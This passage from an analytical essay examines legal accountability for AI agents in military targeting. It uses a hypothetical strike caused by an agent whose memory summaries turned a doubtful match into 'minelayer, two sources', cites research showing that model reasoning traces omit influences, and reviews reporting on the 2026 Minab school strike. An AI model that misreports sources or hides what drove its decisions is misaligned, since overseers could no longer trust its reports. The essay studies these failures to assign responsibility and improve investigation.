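Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, prosecutors of a military commander must prove that:

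- The commander had effective control over the forces.
- Those forces committed a crime, as a result of the commander's failure to control them properly.
- The commander knew of the crime, or should have known in the circumstances.
- The commander failed to take necessary and reasonable steps to prevent it, or to have the culprits investigated and punished.

The United States hasn't joined the statute, but most of its allies have, and American military law recognises a similar doctrine.

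An agent fails the second test because a war crime requires a guilty state of mind, and no court attributes one to software. If an agent wrongly marks a ferry as a warship and an officer honestly believes it, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented. The duty to punish also makes no sense for an agent, since deleting one is maintenance rather than punishment. Sahoo points out that a commander's responsibility also loses its basis when orders no longer change what the agent does.

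It seems better to treat an agent as equipment and ask what the commanders themselves did wrong than to stretch the doctrine by treating the agent as a soldier. The ordinary doctrine still applies when a person commits the crime, for instance when a watch officer knowingly lets an agent list fishing boats as targets.

A long operation makes the other elements harder too. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled, by three votes to two, that commanders are not liable for crimes their subordinates committed before they took over. If a new officer takes charge every four hours, there might be no officer liable for a fault that begins in one watch and kills people in another.

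The same tribunal's appeal judges held in 2001 that information available to commanders can put them on notice even if they never read it. By that standard, an unread note in an agent's memory might count. But the judges were thinking of reports delivered to commanders, and an agent may write thousands of notes, more than any officer could read. A court could reasonably ask whether the system brought the note to anyone's attention and, if not, who decided that it didn't have to.

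### Recklessness and neglect of duty

Direct liability avoids the problem of the missing crime because it is based on what each person did. A person is reckless if they knowingly take an unjustified risk, and negligent if they fail to notice a risk that a careful person would have seen.

Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the school strike in Minab, explains that a war crime under the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, so even gross negligence falls short. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians, so whether recklessness is enough depends partly on the court.

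American military law has a lower bar. Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice makes dereliction of duty a crime. Just Security explains that prosecutors must prove that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to hit a civilian. But Just Security notes that the article covers only people in uniform, which would leave out the company's engineers.

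Commanders often choose lighter measures than criminal charges. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its members, mostly through reprimands and removal from their posts. It brought no criminal charges, on the grounds that nobody had intended to hit a hospital.

Over three days, knowledge of a risk can be spread among so many people that nobody knows enough to count as reckless. The agent may reinterpret "warn of any move to close the strait" hundreds of times, and each officer sees only a few of the results. Written renewals would help, because an officer who signs one can't easily claim not to have known about the permission. The renewal may also clear an officer who gave a sensible reason for renewing.

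### State responsibility

The law of state responsibility is the easiest to apply when the personnel on duty change, because the state stays the same. The conduct of a state's armed forces counts as the state's own, even when they exceed their orders. If an officer uses an AI agent, the state can't avoid responsibility by arguing that the software made the decision.

In 1946 two British warships hit mines in the Corfu Channel, off Albania. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid them, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning. The court also let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence, since Albania controlled the area where better evidence might be. A government whose ship is hit because of an AI agent would be in a similar position to Britain, because the other side would hold the agent's logs.

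A state is normally responsible only if it has broken the law, and governments disagree about what counts as a violation. Just Security describes the duty to attack only military targets as objective, so that a strike on a school is a violation on its face. But the United States holds that an attacker who reasonably and honestly believed a target was lawful has met the duty. On the American view, more mistakes might be lawful if a well-tested agent made them, because relying on it would look reasonable. *War Torts* (2016), by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, proposes instead that states pay for serious harm that autonomous weapons cause, even when nobody has committed a war crime.

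Governments sometimes pay without admitting fault. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay their families $61.8 million and accepted no legal liability.

### Suing the contractor

Families would find it much harder to get money from the company that built an agent. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine pilot who had drowned sued the helicopter's maker over an escape hatch that opened outwards. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor is protected from such claims if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the company warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government didn't.

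This defence is hard to apply to an agent. Nobody can specify precisely how an agent will interpret an order, so a court might decide that the government never approved the behaviour that caused the harm. The duty to warn gives suppliers a good reason to disclose test failures. But a long operation helps suppliers, because the force's data and officers shape the agent's memory, and a supplier could argue that by hour 60 the system was no longer the product it had delivered.

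A second barrier may stop a case before a court considers these questions. The law that lets people sue the US government for negligence excludes claims arising from combat activities in wartime. After the *Vincennes* shootdown, families sued the government and companies that had helped build the ship's combat system. A federal appeals court rejected both sets of claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), treating the clashes in the Gulf as wartime although Congress had not declared war. In 2025 the Supreme Court agreed to consider whether similar protection covers contractors accused of breaking the military's instructions, so older rulings may be an unreliable guide.

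The Pentagon can still enforce its contract with a supplier, for example by withholding payment or demanding repairs. A contract that requires the supplier to report faults, keep old model versions and cooperate with investigators would therefore do more good than the small chance of a lawsuit.

### A strike on the third day

Suppose the agent in the strait runs without the supervision plan described earlier. Its memory has contained the note "possible preparation for minelaying" since hour 40. At hour 53 a boat leaves the northern shore with its transponder off. One subagent finds that the boat's radar outline fits either a minelayer or a work boat. It has a second subagent check for a minelayer, and the second finds a blurred drone image "consistent with" one. At hour 55 the agent condenses its notes and records the boat as "minelayer, two sources".

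At hour 58 an unexplained explosion damages a minehunter. The watch commander gets permission to attack vessels that are laying mines and tells the agent to look for them. At hour 62 the agent reports a boat lowering a large round object over its side. The approving officer reads the file for four minutes and orders a missile strike. The strike kills nine people on the boat, a civilian tender that maintains navigation buoys. The agent had copied the harbour sailing schedule, which listed the tender's job, into its memory at hour 31.

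| Person | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | In tests, summaries sometimes dropped words such as "possible" | Told the force, or kept every claim linked to its source |
| Fielding authority | The agent had approval only for peacetime surveillance | Had software block it from naming targets |
| Watch commander, hours 40–44 | The minelaying warning was an inference | Asked why the fishing boats had stayed in port |
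| Watch commander, hours 52–56 | The boat might be a work boat | Recorded the doubt on the handover sheet |
| Watch commander, hours 56–60 | The new task went beyond the agent's approval | Asked for a new approval or given the task to analysts |
| Watch commander, hours 60–64 | The sheet said "minelayer, two sources" | Opened both sources |
| Approving officer | The boat was 40 minutes from the shipping lane, and the only image was blurred | Radioed the boat or waited for a better image |

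Much of the harm came from the words "two sources", which implied that the second match was independent of the first. Suppose there are ten work boats in the area for every minelayer, and a match like the radar's is five times as likely for a minelayer as for a work boat. After one match, the chance that the boat is a minelayer is 33% (odds of 5 to 10). A second, independent match of the same strength would raise it to 71% (25 to 10). But the second subagent was looking for what the first had suggested, so its answer added very little and the chance stayed close to 33%.

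An inquiry that follows Elish's pattern would stop at the approving officer. This officer deserves serious blame, because the law of war requires those who decide on an attack to verify it, and there were 40 minutes to do so. A prosecutor might argue recklessness. But the commander at hours 56–60 committed the clearest breach of duty by knowingly using the agent outside its approval, and an inquiry that looked only at the last four minutes would miss this. The fielding authority knew the limit and relied on busy officers to enforce it. The developer could lose the *Boyle* defence because of its silence, though it might still be protected under *Koohi*.

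The other three watch commanders are harder to judge. The one at hours 60–64 had a sheet that showed no uncertainty, and automation bias would have made it feel safe. The four commanders and the approving officer didn't check independently, because each relied on what the one before had accepted. If their checks had been independent, and each had an even chance of catching the error, all five would have missed it only about 3% of the time.

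So this version of the case has no responsibility gap, because several people could and should have prevented the strike. But no one person's fault seems as serious as the nine deaths.

There could have been a real responsibility gap if the developer had disclosed the fault, the approval had covered naming targets, each officer had followed a sound procedure, and the boat had been 90 seconds from a crowded ferry. Everyone might then have acted reasonably. In that case, Matthias and Sparrow would be right that no individual deserves blame, though people who follow sound procedures without AI also sometimes kill the wrong people. The state could still pay compensation, and it should then ask whether it was right to rely on the agent for this job.

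### Records an investigator needs

This tracing is possible only if the force has kept the right records, because people's memories are not enough. Several of the *Vincennes* crew reported that the airliner was descending towards them, but data from the ship's combat system showed that it had been climbing.

Zhu and colleagues point out that researchers developed most methods of explaining AI for models that give a single answer, not for agents that take many steps. Besides the inputs, the tool calls and the model version, an investigator would need at least:

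- every message between agents
- each version of the memory, with the source of every note and the full text that any summary replaced
- the model's instructions and settings
- each order, correction and change of authority, with the name of the officer
- what each officer's screen displayed, what they opened and for how long.

Forces tend to neglect the last item. Without it, investigators can establish what information the agent gave an officer but not whether the warning was on the first screen or the ninth, and the officer is likely to get the blame.

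Ordinary software should write the log to a place where neither the agent nor the unit can alter it. One method adds to each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that if an entry is changed later, it no longer matches the code in the next one. A copy should go immediately to an office outside the chain of command. If enacted, the incident repository and record-keeping duties in the Senate committee's draft would provide a place for these records.

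### Whether an agent's reasoning is evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text can omit what influenced their decisions, so investigators can't rely on it as a complete account. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, tested this by adding hints about the answer to test questions and selecting cases where the hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

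Those models are old, and newer ones may do better or worse. But the result shows that a clear and sensible explanation can leave out what caused a decision. An explanation the agent gives after the event is even weaker evidence, because it may be a new guess based on the same log investigators have. Some suppliers also give customers only a summary of the reasoning.

The agent's written reasoning is still useful as a lead. If the agent wrote "two sources agree", investigators should look up both sources. They can then test the suspected cause by restoring the agent's saved memory from just before the decision, changing one thing and running the agent many times.

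Suppose investigators run the buoy tender decision 100 times in each condition. The agent names the boat as a target 88 times with its memory intact, 85 times without the minelaying note, and 84 times without the "two sources" label. With both notes removed, it does so only 9 times, so either was enough to cause the error. An investigator who removed only one note at a time might conclude that neither mattered. Investigators therefore have to remove notes in combination, which quickly becomes a lot of work when there are thousands.

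This method needs the exact model that was in use, which the supplier may have withdrawn. During a rerun, the agent may also request data that it did not request originally, and investigators then have to simulate the answer. The results are therefore good evidence of what tends to drive the agent's decisions, but weaker evidence of what drove the decision under investigation.

### Tracing an error through several agents

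If every note records its sources, investigators can work backwards from the strike to the earliest statement that the original data doesn't support. They can then work forwards to find every other conclusion that relied on it. In Sahoo's scheme, such an audit also flags the bad source for all other agents, which matters when they are still operating.

Sometimes this search finds no faulty part because, as Richard and colleagues warn, faults that emerge between agents are hard to attribute to any one of them. In the buoy tender case, the first subagent correctly reported two possibilities, and the second correctly reported that a blurred image was consistent with one of them. The error came from counting these reports as separate sources. Whoever designed or approved the rule for combining reports is responsible for that error, and a contract should specify whether that is the supplier or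 the force. Otherwise, when several companies' agents work together, each company can deny responsibility by showing that its own product worked correctly.

### The strike on the school in Minab

The most important recent inquiry concerns a missile strike on the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. The missiles hit during morning lessons on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran. No AI agent is known to have carried out the strike.

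Officials told reporters that within two weeks, an American investigation had found the United States responsible. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) noted that this contradicted President Trump, who had blamed Iran. Just Security identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile, which no other country in the war was known to operate. Michigan Public (2026) reported that at least 165 civilians were killed, while Iranian state media put the dead at 168 children and 14 adults.

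The broad cause is also fairly clear. The building was once part of a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard navy. According to Just Security, it gained its own fence, public entrances, a painted sports field and brightly coloured walls between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still labelled it as part of the base, and officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, reportedly used that label to prepare the strike without checking it. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reported that Iran's navy had not been a high priority for the agency. People familiar with the strike told the Washington Post (2026) that officials had thought the building was an arms depot.

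It is less clear why nobody corrected the label, and accounts differ on who was responsible. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, wrote that an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but nobody saw the note because it was in a tool not linked to the target database. That would be a failure by whoever ran the two systems. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote that the analyst's concerns "were not heeded" and that the Pentagon kept revalidating the school as a target, which suggests that reviewers failed repeatedly.

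The most serious account concerns senior commanders. In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reported for CNN that databases contained warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. According to Cohen's sources, commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets at the start of the war. All three accounts could be true, since a label can go uncorrected through a lost note, careless reviews and an ignored warning.

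Officials have played down AI's part in the error. The New York Times reported in March that investigators had considered whether AI was to blame, and that officials thought human error more likely. Sources gave a similar account in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Kaine's letter partly supports this account because it describes the school as already on a preselected list, so software did not have to find it that morning.

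But that doesn't settle whether software contributed to the mistake. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets. Reports about Claude's role inside Maven conflict. The Decoder wrote that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times wrote that it doesn't directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest. Maven could have ranked the school highly, or presented an old label without showing how old it was. Just Security raises the possibility that such a tool "laundered" the error by making it look like fresh analysis. The denials came from anonymous officials early in the investigation, and the public has seen no logs that could confirm them.

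The legal dispute follows from these gaps. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that the United States did not take all feasible precautions and wants it to investigate the strike as a war crime. Just Security agrees that relying on such old data is hard to reconcile with the duty to take such precautions, but thinks a war crimes conviction is unlikely because nobody seems to have known that the building was a school. It considers dereliction of duty a more realistic charge.

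That analysis dates from March, before Cohen's July report. If commanders knew that their data was badly out of date and went ahead anyway, dereliction becomes easier to argue, and perhaps recklessness too. That knowledge wouldn't prove that they meant to hit a school, since the reported warnings were about the age of the intelligence. Just Security also rules out command responsibility, partly because it requires that a commander knew of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information. The Rome Statute applies that test to civilian superiors and a lower one, "should have known", to military commanders. Even under the lower test, command responsibility would require a crime by a subordinate.

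Investigators also have to explain why the strikes continued. According to Just Security, three missiles hit the compound. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents, and the second missile hit that room. It isn't known whether anyone could have reviewed the result of the first strike and stopped the others, or whether all three had been launched as a set.

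The inquiry is now disputed too. According to Cohen, a general from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the report in April, and Central Command then held on to it. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which DIA analysts examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. An official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage, and that the delay resulted from failures going back years. The sources suspected damage control. The year before, a similar DIA assessment had contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, and the agency's director lost his job.

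As of July, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released any findings (Associated Press, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Trump said he doubted there could be a conclusive report, and suggested without evidence that images of American missile fragments might be AI-generated. In October, Common Dreams (2026) reported in *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* that the Pentagon would withhold the report until after the midterm elections. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it since.

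A useful report would include the full history of the school's entry in the target database: who revalidated it and when, which software displayed it before the strike, whether that software also showed the warning about old data, and who decided to go ahead.
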